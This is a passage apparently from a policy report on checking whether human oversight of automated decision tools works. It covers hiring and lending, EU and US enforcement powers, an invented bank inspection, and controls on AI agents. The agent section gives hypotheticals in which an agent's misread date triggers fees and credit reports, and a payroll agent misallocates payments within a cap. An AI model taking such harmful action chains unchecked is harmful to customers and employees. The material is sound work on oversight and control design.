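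A measure becomes less reliable once reviewers have a reason to influence it. Suppose the lender sets a target override rate of 4 per cent to match the tool's error rate. Officers could meet it by overriding 40 of the 1,000 files at random, which would correct one or two errors and introduce about 38. The EDPS suggests that management periodically review both override frequency and error detection rate as performance indicators. Neither should be a target for individual officers, and override frequency is of little use to management without an audit of which overrides were right.

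Seeded tests are harder to manipulate because officers do not know which files are planted. But officers can warn each other about planted files, so a lender would need a steady supply of new cases. Testing organisations limit how often they reuse a question for the same reason.

The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can also make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly, which is the behaviour that monitoring is supposed to measure. Its draft cites a Polish employment service where staff, fearing punishment, rarely departed from the algorithm's outcome. The authority thinks reviewers should not suffer for an honest mistake, but it also expects organisations to check the quality of reviewers' work. The draft suggests giving reviewers their own results as feedback, which is one way to do both. As with the logs in a case file, this works best if the lender keeps the results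 out of performance reviews.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Seeded tests work best with errors of fact. If the tool reads a monthly income of 3,100 euros as 310, everyone can agree that the recommendation is based on a mistake. Whether an irregular income is steady enough for a loan is a matter of judgement, and a test limited to misread figures provides little evidence of how well officers make such judgements.

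*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that, without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any form of oversight afterwards as the best available. The lender can guard against this by writing down, before a test, what counts as an error and which result would lead it to change the process. The paper also notes that tests with real reviewers are expensive and that it is unclear how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. It suggests starting with a checklist and adding a test where the answers are unclear. The cheaper indicators could also help the lender decide when to test. For example, a sudden fall in overrides after an update would be a good reason to plant errors.

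For questions of judgement, the lender can ask a panel of experienced officers to decide a sample of files without seeing the tool's answer or the original decision. When the panel disagrees, the lender should report the split cases separately instead of forcing a verdict. Suppose the panel examines the 36 overrides and supports the officer in 12, supports the tool in 18 and splits on 6. The net number of errors added by the overrides then ranges from 0, if the officers were right in all 6 split cases, to 12, if they were wrong in all 6. The lender can therefore rule out that the overrides reduced the number of errors.

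## What investigations and studies found in practice

### Employers who believed that people decided

The ICO spoke with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers generally required hiring managers to review applicants' scores and choose by hand who went on to the next stage, so most thought their tools only supported decisions. But the ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

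The problem was worst for low scorers. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at these applicants' scores or answers, and in some cases nobody intervened at all. In the case with red, amber and green scores, the same manager, using the same dashboard, made the decisions on green applicants but left those on red applicants to the automated system. An employer that checked only the reviews of people it hired would find careful review every time and miss these automated decisions.

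The number of applications helps explain this. One company in the ICO's *Key findings*, a chapter of the same report, receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Spending three minutes on each of the 9,900 unsuccessful applications would take one person 495 hours, or about 13 weeks of full-time work. Companies buy scoring tools to avoid this work. The ICO noticed the conflict between efficiency and human involvement most when employers were rejecting applicants.

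Employers who did not think they were automating decisions had not put in place the legal safeguards for automated decisions, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection. Many also had not fully assessed whether their results were biased, but a few regularly reviewed outcomes for bias.

The ICO describes its work as voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation", and it named no employers or tools. It studied processes rather than outcomes, so its findings do not show how many good applicants lost a job because a manager only glanced at their answers. The volunteers were also not a random sample. Employers with something to hide had good reason not to take part, so practice elsewhere could be worse, but the ICO also concentrated on companies that use these tools, and many employers do not.

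The ICO's executive summary concludes that many employers are "likely" relying on solely automated decisions, which is more cautious than the wording in its chapter on human involvement. *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, omits that caution and reports that employers "often rely solely" on the tools. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent automated rejections entirely.

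### Polish counsellors who hardly ever changed a profile

The ICO did not publish figures on how often managers disagreed with a score, but Poland's labour ministry published such figures for its job centres. From 2014 to 2019, these centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that the software took 8 of its 24 answers from existing records and a counsellor entered the rest after an interview. The software put about a third of people in the third profile, which shut them out of most forms of support. Nobody could appeal, but counsellors could change a profile they thought was wrong.

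According to ministry data from 2015, counsellors used the option in 0.58 per cent of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives a rounder figure of just under 1 in 100. Many counsellors knew about the option, because 49.3 per cent had used it at least once.

Counsellors could accept a profile without doing anything more, but to change one they had to type a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a highlighted warning that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

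In Poland, software that recorded every override and asked for a reason discouraged counsellors from overriding it, because they had to explain themselves only when they disagreed with it. An inspector would normally welcome both features. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the remedy of requiring a documented reason for agreement as well. That would have made agreeing as much work as overriding, but understaffed offices would have had extra paperwork in more than 99 per cent of cases.

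Automation bias probably explains little of why job centre staff accepted nearly all the profiling tool's results. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Staff with such a low opinion of the tool are unlikely to have deferred to its expertise. Training them to be aware of automation bias, which is the AI Act's main measure against overreliance, would not have made it safer for them to disagree with the tool.

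The correction rate also does not capture much of what the counsellors did, because they influenced profiles through the answers they entered. One question, about why a person found it difficult to take up work, had 22 possible answers, but homelessness was not among them. Some counsellors chose the nearest answer, such as "too much competition" for someone without a registered address. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked.

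Counsellors also differed in how they treated the result. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that many saw the computer as making the decision, while others treated the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis or adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. So people had real influence over Polish profiles, but much of it came before the software calculated anything. The ICO's draft criteria would not count data entry as meaningful involvement, and entering data did nothing to catch the software's mistakes.

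The ministry's figure does not show how many profiles were wrong. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, which makes it hard to believe that only one profile in 170 needed correcting. An external audit cited in the EDPS briefing found that police officers in Spain followed VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases, but this figure is similarly hard to interpret.

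The Polish government abolished profiling after the Constitutional Court ruled against it in 2018. The court objected that the government, not parliament, had decided which data the tool could use. Its ruling therefore did not settle whether the counsellors' oversight had been adequate.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, argued that failures of human oversight have deeper causes than poor administration. He examined 41 policies that provide for human oversight of government algorithms (Green 2021, revised 2022). Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some emphasise that officials may depart from its advice, and some require human input to be meaningful.

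Green argues that people cannot reliably perform the functions that all three approaches give them. Policies that rely on people in this way can also do harm by making a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When the algorithm hurts someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

Green would therefore require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify including it in the decision at all and to support its proposed form of oversight with empirical evidence. The public would then review this justification democratically, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

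The paper surveys policies and reviews other people's experiments, but it did not test any reviewers itself. Later evidence from the UK supports its point about legitimacy. Employers who said that hiring managers made the decisions had therefore not given applicants the safeguards for automated decisions. The employers may have believed what they said, but rejected applicants still went without those safeguards.

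Governments have adopted only part of Green's proposal. Canada's published impact assessments and the AI Act's fundamental rights assessments require public bodies to describe their oversight in advance. Neither requires democratic approval, or evidence that reviewers catch a system's errors, before the system can be used. A 2023 proposal by Laux, summarised by the EDPS, would go further by having organisations disclose the results of empirical tests of their oversight.

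An agency could satisfy Green's proposal with evidence from the wrong setting, such as an experiment on volunteers who had no queue of people waiting. To avoid this, the agency would need to run a trial under realistic conditions and repeat it once the system was in use.

Green's claim about what people can do is harder to assess than the claim about legitimacy, because later experiments found that people fail in different ways.

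### Professionals who ignored the AI and still absorbed its bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. To simulate job performance, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To simulate loan repayment, they received a small sum that tripled in value and chose how much of it to return.

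The researchers then trained models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy from about 91 per cent to about 85 per cent.

In the main experiment, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. 460 people decided alone, 474 saw grades from a fair model, and 477 saw grades from a generic model. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

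| Group | Effect of gender on choices | Effect of nationality on choices |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No gender discrimination | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Discriminated against Italians |

The professionals followed the generic models, which strongly favoured men, as readily as the fair ones, so the warning evidently did not protect female applicants.

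This looks like automation bias, but the professionals did not follow either kind of model closely. Even when one applicant had a clearly better overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The two findings are compatible because a small influence in the same direction adds up over thousands of choices. An employer could see its managers often disagree with a tool, conclude that they think independently, and still end up with the tool's bias in its hiring figures.

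The experiment supports the conclusion that oversight did not prevent discrimination, but it doesn't show that oversight was useless. It compares people who used an AI with people who decided alone, but not with the generic model's own decisions. Because the professionals followed that model so loosely, they probably weakened its preference for men and also lost most of its accuracy.

The paper also concludes that people overrode the fair AI to favour candidates they preferred. In the data, preferences did affect choices even when the AI was fair, but no more than they did without an AI.

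Adding numbers does not closely resemble a real job, and each professional saw only six facts about an applicant and no CV. The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, who questioned the choice of characteristics but saw a resemblance to their own work. They tended to put the company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's summary of the study, recommends such guidance and also recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

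In March 2026, Kaya and Bogers (2026) wrote that studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and combined hiring decisions "remain scarce".

### When people accept wrong answers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took more work, and people with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. The Polish justification box imposed this kind of extra work on counsellors, who also risked annoying a supervisor.

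Some recently measured rates of automation bias are fairly low. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public. Participants first identified something themselves, then saw advice. The researchers defined automation bias as switching to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended, and the rate was below 10 per cent in both groups. This measure leaves out people who miss a problem because the AI did not point it out, which may be the more common danger for someone who monitors a system all day.

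The evidence of automation bias was much weaker in experiments where experts did realistic work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks that fitted their work. Several of the nine had recruited online crowd workers, who have an incentive to finish quickly, for tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend.

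This counts against a strong version of Green's claim, since some people seem able to resist bad advice when they know the subject and care about the result. But expertise is not enough. In experiments described earlier, wrong AI answers misled the radiologists who read 50 mammograms and the physicians who classified heart sounds. Experts can also end up working under conditions like a crowd worker's. A loan officer who has to clear 400 files a day, for example, has a strong incentive to finish quickly.

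Evidence on how to improve review is limited, despite the many recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also suggests presenting a range instead of a single figure, but gives no trial results. Another design it lists, asking reviewers for a judgement before showing them the system's recommendation, did not protect the physicians in the heart-sound experiment.

Practising with system failures looks more promising. The EDPS reports research in which people who experienced failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards. Airport security builds such practice into daily work with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS gives no detection figures, so the example is better evidence that an organisation can run such tests continuously than that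 the tests help screeners catch more real threats.

Improvements and problems can both fade over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. A trial that ended after the first few months would have overestimated the tool's lasting influence. A short trial could also overestimate the lasting effect of a new review screen that makes officers more careful for only a month.

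### A trial that measured outcomes

Medicine offers a better model for such trials. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reported on a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists supported by AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms.

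To calculate these percentages, the researchers had to know about cancers that the radiologists had missed. They could count those that doctors diagnosed between screenings. These cancers were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so what the radiologists found at screening is stronger evidence for AI.

The trial tested how AI assistance affected radiologists' performance, but not how well they oversaw the AI. No group of women had their scans read by AI alone, so the results cannot show what the radiologists added or how many of the AI's mistakes they corrected. The radiologists could have accepted every wrong suggestion and still done better overall if the AI pointed out enough tumours that they would have missed. A hospital could not use the 80.5 per cent figure as proof that its staff would notice if the software began to fail.

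Still, the trial shows that an organisation can judge how people and software work together by the results. The Polish job centres could have tried something similar, for instance by letting counsellors in randomly chosen offices correct profiles without writing a justification, then comparing how many people found work across offices. Employers never see how rejected applicants would have performed. They could learn something by interviewing a random sample of low scorers, though some of those interviews would not lead to a hire.

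### Why practice departs from policy

Research on oversight long focused on individuals' cognitive limits. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) uses the Polish case in *How Context Matters* to argue that policy, organisation, professional standards and technology also shape what frontline staff can do. The cases and experiments point to five practical causes, and usually more than one applied.

Lack of time is the easiest problem to measure. In 2014, Polish counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed people each. By December of that year, the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per required question. The next year, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors skipped some of the questions. Even people who choose their own pace limit their review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar,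 Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), based on interviews with 17 developers who use AI to write software, found that they choose efficient oversight over perfect oversight.

Giving reviewers more time achieves little if the organisation rewards speed. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices from the differences. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, internal policies and performance targets favoured volume over accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review. They had the power to override the system and, at least in theory, understood enough to do so. With more time, they would probably have processed more notices instead of checking each one more carefully.

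Explanations in the interface can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients, some with recommendations from a machine learning model. Their choices became significantly less accurate when the model was wrong and gave a limited, easily understood explanation. A provider that adds short explanations to help reviewers could therefore make its tool's mistakes harder to catch. It would have to test the explanations on cases where the tool is wrong, because they will seem to work well on the others.

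Managers can stop staff from using an override that the software provides. The Polish system let counsellors change a profile, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Their staff were under the same pressure. An inspector who tested the software would have found the control the law required, but would have had to talk to counsellors to learn that some managers restricted its use.

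Reviewers may also lack information. The Basque Country gave judges a score, originally developed for the police, for the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret the scores and were unsure how to use them in a decision. In the JRC's interviews, participants complained that nobody told them whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well. Without such feedback, a manager with ten years' experience may never have learned that they wrongly rejected good applicants.

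These causes mostly explain why reviewers accept AI advice too often. The professionals in the JRC experiment, by contrast, had no supervisor to fear and could reject the AI's advice with one click. They used that freedom to make choices that were often worse than the AI's and still affected by their own preferences. An organisation that gives reviewers more time and authority gives their judgement more weight, so it also has to find out how good that judgement is.

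## How regulators and auditors check oversight

The ICO learned how managers treat low-scoring applicants from employers who had volunteered to talk. An authority needs a legal power to demand the same information from a reluctant employer. The AI Act creates several such powers, but authorities cannot yet use most of them to check human oversight.

### Before a system goes on sale

Conformity assessment is the process of checking that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it reaches the market. In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider carries out this assessment alone under Article 43. The company behind the hiring tool would confirm that its quality management system complies with the Act, compare its technical documentation with the requirements, including those on oversight, and check that it developed the tool as documented. It would then sign a declaration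 of conformity and add the CE mark.

Biometric systems are the exception. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards can either assess itself or pay a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state. If no suitable standard or official substitute exists, or the provider followed only part of one, it must use a notified body. Because the oversight standard is late, some biometric providers that would otherwise have assessed themselves could have to use one. AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the product's own assessment, which often involves a notified body too.

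Lawmakers justified self-assessment partly by arguing that existing certifiers mostly have experience in product safety. That is reasonable, but it leaves a provider to judge whether people can "effectively" oversee its own product, and a vague requirement is easier to pass when the provider assesses itself. An outside assessor could test only the design, because the assessment takes place before any employer has appointed a reviewer.

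### What authorities can demand afterwards

Under Article 21, a national authority can make a reasoned request for all the documents needed to demonstrate conformity, and for the system's automatic logs if the provider controls them. Article 74, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also gives authorities "full access" to a provider's documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test the system, where their work requires it. According to an annotated copy of *Article 74*, an authority can access source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has either exhausted other tests and audits or found them insufficient.

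These powers give authorities detailed access to the software but little information about the people reviewing its output. Source code could show that the hiring tool lets a manager reject an applicant without opening the answers, but not how often managers do it. The authority has to go to the employer to find that out. CMS, another law firm, explains that the AI Act makes operators, including deployers, subject to the EU's general market surveillance regulation. That regulation lets authorities demand documents and inspect premises unannounced, and the European Commission's *Article 74* page notes that they can also exercise powers remotely.

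If a system presents a risk and does not comply with the Act, Article 79 requires the authority to order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but still endanger people's health, safety or rights. An authority could use it against a hiring tool that passed every test in the oversight standard if managers keep missing the tool's mistakes.

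Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its duties, or a deployer that breaches its duties under Article 26, can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). A bank with a turnover of 2 billion euros could be fined up to 60 million. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information carries a separate fine of up to 7.5 million euros or 1 per cent. An employer also risks that fine if it tells an inspector that managers read every application when its own logs show otherwise. Article 27 is not among the duties that carry the 3 per cent fine, so penalties for a missing fundamental rights impact assessment depend on national law.

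The Omnibus postponed Article 21 along with the other high-risk duties, under the timetable set out in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. ComplexDiscovery reports that the Act's general application date remained August 2026, so Article 74 is in force. Authorities can therefore investigate high-risk systems, although the high-risk duties they would enforce do not yet apply.

| Power | Position in December 2026 |
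|---|---|
| Investigations and fines over human involvement under data protection law | In use |
| Supervision of financial firms' technology under the EU's DORA rules | In use since January 2025 |
| Investigations under Article 74 | In force, but the oversight duties have not started |
| Fines under Article 99 | Available only for duties that already apply, such as the bans on certain uses of AI |
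| Requests for documents and logs under Article 21 | Waits for the high-risk dates |
| Conformity assessment | Providers must complete it once the high-risk dates arrive |

### Banks already have inspectors

Authorities that supervise hiring tools will probably depend a good deal on complaints. Banks, by contrast, already have supervisors who examine them regularly. Under Article 74(6) of the AI Act, the financial supervisor is normally also the market surveillance authority for financial institutions' high-risk systems, provided the system is directly connected with financial services (reproduced in Pehlivan, Forg and Valcke, 2024, *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*). A bank's credit tool and its hiring tool could therefore have different inspectors.

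In the United States, examiners have been checking banks' models for much longer. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) called for "effective challenge" of banks' models, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Those people needed the right incentives, competence and influence. Staff who validated a model should generally not have built or used it. Banks were to review each model at least once a year and test whether staff followed policies as specified. They were also to analyse overrides, because a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, can mean that the model needs rebuilding.

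SR 11-7 came fairly close to verifying oversight because it called for testing whether staff follow policy, which auditors call testing operating effectiveness. But it focused mainly on the model, so a bank could have first-rate experts challenge its credit model once a year while its loan officers accepted every score the model produced.

The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states in a footnote that generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope of this guidance", although a bank's general risk management should still determine how it controls them. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and drops the annual review and the passage on overrides. Non-compliance with it "will not result in supervisory criticism", but examiners can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an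 unsafe or unsound practice. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks, also withdrew the examiners' handbook on model risk and 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring.

The exclusion can leave part of a loan decision outside the April guidance. Suppose a bank scores the courier with a statistical formula and has a language model summarise the bank statements for the loan officer. The guidance covers the score but not the summary, which may influence the officer more.

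The OCC (2026) partly filled this gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which the framework calls "super intelligence", following an executive order. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), human-in-the-loop means that someone reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, and human-on-the-loop means active monitoring by someone with the "authority and practical ability to intervene". An examiner could check for practical ability separately, since a person who watches 50 agents at once may have the authority to intervene but not the ability. The framework also has a heading for assurance, which covers evidence that controls continue to work.

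The OCC suggests that a bank may classify a system's risk partly by the degree of human oversight. This makes sense if the oversight works, but it is also risky. A bank could have an officer review its credit tool's decisions, give the tool a lower risk rating because of the officer, and then do less testing of whether the officer catches errors. The European Commission's draft guidelines avoid this problem because human involvement doesn't affect how a system is classified under them.

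The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and according to a footnote, a human reviewed, edited and approved it. That statement is the weakest kind of evidence in the auditors' ranking.

Neither American document binds banks, but Schroeder (2026) reports in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks usually follow such guidance closely. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination, but so far mainly to gather facts. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. Their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

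### When the technology fails

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and most other financial firms to manage and report IT failures, whether or not AI is involved. Suppose an update to a bank's credit tool mixes up its records, and for one day loan officers see other applicants' scores. The bank discovers this at 09:00 and at 11:00 classifies the incident as "major", based on factors such as the number of customers affected. It then has four hours from the classification, until 15:00, to notify its supervisor. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the notification, and a final one within a month after that.

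Once the high-risk duties apply, the AI Act could also cover that day's events. If the mix-up infringed rules that protect fundamental rights, it would count as a serious incident. The bank would have to tell the provider and the market surveillance authority, and the provider would normally have up to 15 days to report it. The financial supervisor will often be that authority, so it could receive two sets of reports about the same faulty update.

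DORA also requires a bank's contracts for critical or important services to let the bank and its supervisor inspect and audit the provider. A supervisor could use these rights now to obtain records of the mix-up, without waiting for Article 21.

If the tool works perfectly and the officers accept every score unread, there is no incident to report under DORA. A real incident is still useful for checking oversight, because it works as an unplanned seeded test. If the officers saw 200 wrong scores that day and questioned only three, the bank has important evidence about how well they review scores, which a report covering only the software will omit.

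### Inspecting one control

A hypothetical EU bank refuses 6,000 loan applications a year. Its policy requires an officer to open the applicant's bank statements before any refusal, and a supervisor wants to know whether officers do so.

The inspector first requests the policy, the provider's instructions, the training records and the officers' lending limits. An inspector can find design flaws in these documents, such as a step that the instructions require but the policy omits. Here the documents appear sound, but they cannot show what anyone did.

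The inspector next draws a sample, which requires a complete list of refusals. The bank supplies 6,000 case numbers, and the inspector compares that total with the number of refusal letters the mailing system sent. If the system sent 6,200 letters, 200 refusals have no case file, and those may be the ones that nobody reviewed. The inspector then picks 60 cases at random to estimate how common a problem is, and separately takes the 20 fastest refusals, which are more likely to include the worst examples. The inspector leaves these fast cases out of the rate because they would exaggerate the problem.

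The bank gets a fixed time to produce the case files, as in a proof drill, and the inspector checks them against the event logs. This step exposes a policy that exists only on paper, because it compares what the bank told its staff to do with what they did. In 9 of the 60 random cases (15 per cent), the officer refused the loan without opening the statements, yet several of those officers had written "income reviewed" as part of the reason. Allowing for chance, the true share is probably between 8 and 26 per cent, or roughly 500 to 1,600 refusals a year.

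The inspector interviews the officers one at a time, without their managers, and asks each to work through a case on the screen. The officers explain that the statements take a minute to load and that managers expect 60 decisions a day. The daily target is therefore the cause, and retraining the officers would not help much.

Interviews can also reveal that a policy exists only on paper when the logs don't show this. Officers may open every statement and still believe that overruling the tool will get them into trouble, as the Polish counsellors did.

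To find out whether the skipped step mattered, an experienced officer from elsewhere decides the nine cases again without seeing the score or the original decision. This officer would have approved two of them. Competent people can disagree about a loan, so the result suggests harm but doesn't prove it. The inspector also tests the override by entering an invented applicant in a test copy of the system, overruling the refusal and checking the resulting letter. If the letter is still a refusal, the override button on the officer's screen has no effect.

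Auditors usually record a finding as a requirement, the facts, the cause and the effect. Here it might read: "Policy requires officers to open bank statements before refusing a loan. In 9 of 60 randomly selected refusals, officers did not open them because daily targets left too little time. Two of the nine applicants might otherwise have received loans." The bank then gets a deadline to fix the problem, after which the inspector draws a new sample.

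The legal consequences depend on where the requirement came from. If the provider's instructions require officers to open the statements, the bank will be in breach of Article 26(1) once that article applies. If only the bank's own policy requires it, the bank may not have breached the AI Act, although a supervisor could still object to weak internal controls under banking law. This rewards vague policies, because an inspector has much less to compare with the logs if a bank has promised only "appropriate human review".

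An American examiner with the same nine files would need to connect them to a violation of law or an unsafe practice before criticising the bank. A departure from the April guidance would not be enough on its own. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks.

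### What a certificate is worth

A company may answer questions about oversight with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. To get one, it hires a certification body, whose auditors first review the documents for its AI management system, then visit to check whether staff use it. The certificate lasts three years, with at least one shorter audit a year. Since 2025, another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for the auditors.

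The certificate shows that an outside auditor examined the management system and found that it met the standard. It is stronger evidence than a policy document, because auditors look at records and talk to staff. It does not show that anyone reviewed a particular loan well, because auditors look at samples and mostly check whether staff follow the procedures that the company chose. If a procedure requires an officer to confirm each refusal with a click, a log of those clicks shows that staff follow it, even if the officers did not review the applications carefully.

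Anyone who receives a certificate should read its scope, because it may cover the team that develops the credit tool but not the department where officers use it. Since ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, certification does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

### Who pays the inspector, and how many there are

A company chooses and pays its certification body, and can switch to another next time. International rules forbid these bodies from consulting on management systems, and the AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor may still want to keep a client. Supervisors also have this problem to some degree. The OCC is funded by fees from national banks, which can convert to state charters if they dislike its supervision.

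Inside banks, SR 11-7 relied on separating the people who validated a model from those who built it. The 2026 guidance says that the quality of validation depends on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure". The guidance has a point, since validators in a separate department can still be timid. But an examiner can find out in an afternoon who reports to whom, while judging rigour takes far longer.

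Time also limits how much inspectors can check. Bank examinations involve teams of up to a dozen people and can take six to twelve weeks, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). A team working without a break could complete four to eight a year, and human review of one credit tool would be a small part of each. In the invented inspection, reading the 80 files at half an hour each would take one person a working week before the first interview. A bank supervisor can occasionally spend that much time, but an authority responsible for thousands of employers, without knowing whether many of them use a hiring tool, will be able to inspect very few.

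Software could do much of this work. If the logs record which documents an officer opened, a simple search would find every refusal where the officer did not open the statements, so the inspector would not need a sample to count them. The inspector could then spend more time on interviews and repeated decisions. However, the search will work only at lenders whose logs record more than Article 12 requires.

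### Enforcement so far

The AI Act's high-risk duties on human oversight do not apply yet, so no authority can have fined a company for breaching them. The Dutch fine against Uber, which Uber is appealing, came under data protection law and was based partly on a finding that no human intervened at all. A case against a company whose reviewers were present but careless would be harder to prove, because the authority would need the kind of evidence the inspector collected at the invented bank.

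RiskTemplate (2026), which sells compliance templates, describes a 2.5 million dollar settlement that the attorney general of Massachusetts announced with a student loan company in July 2025. The company's AI underwriting model allegedly disadvantaged applicants by race and immigration status, and the company had to set up testing, controls and risk assessments. The case concerned biased results rather than inattentive reviewers. Regulators may well prefer such cases because they can calculate refusal rates for different groups from a lender's own data, without establishing whether a loan officer read the file.

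## Oversight of AI agents that take many actions

A loan officer who reviews a credit score has one output to accept or reject. An AI agent is harder to review because it carries out a task through a series of actions, with little step-by-step direction. To settle a complaint about a late fee, an agent might read the customer's account, look up the lender's policy, refund the fee, write to the customer and close the case.

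### Ten thousand actions a day

A hypothetical lender has 50 agents that handle customers' requests. Each agent takes 200 actions a day, and a person needs 30 seconds to review one action.

50 agents × 200 actions = 10,000 actions a day

10,000 × 30 seconds = 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours

To review everything, the lender would need at least 12 people working 7.5-hour days without a break. Each agent would also wait 100 minutes a day for approval, even if a reviewer were always free.

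Those 12 people could still approve every step of a harmful sequence. For example, a lender's agent might misread the date of a payment, then mark the account as overdue, add a late fee, send a warning letter and report a missed payment to a credit agency. The lender's policy requires all of these steps for an overdue account, so a reviewer who sees only the late fee has no reason to reject it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a similar supply-chain example in which an agent invents an inventory figure and later steps order too much or too little stock.

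Linked actions also make per-action accuracy figures misleading. If the lender's agent takes 20 actions on each customer's case, and each is right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 18 per cent of cases will contain at least one wrong action.

IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". An organisation therefore has to decide which actions people will review and what controls will restrain the agents the rest of the time.

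### Limits on what an agent can do

The simplest control is to make some actions impossible. For example, an agent that answers questions about account balances needs permission to read accounts but not to change them. IMDA recommends giving each agent only the tools and data that its task requires. It prefers system-enforced limits over written instructions, which an agent may "forget", and advises that users should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than their own.

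One IMDA case study covers Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company with a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the HR director issues an authorisation that defines which employees' records the agent can access and caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. The authorisation is good evidence that a person set the limit, but it doesn't show whether individual payments are correct, because the agent could overpay one employee and underpay another without reaching the cap.

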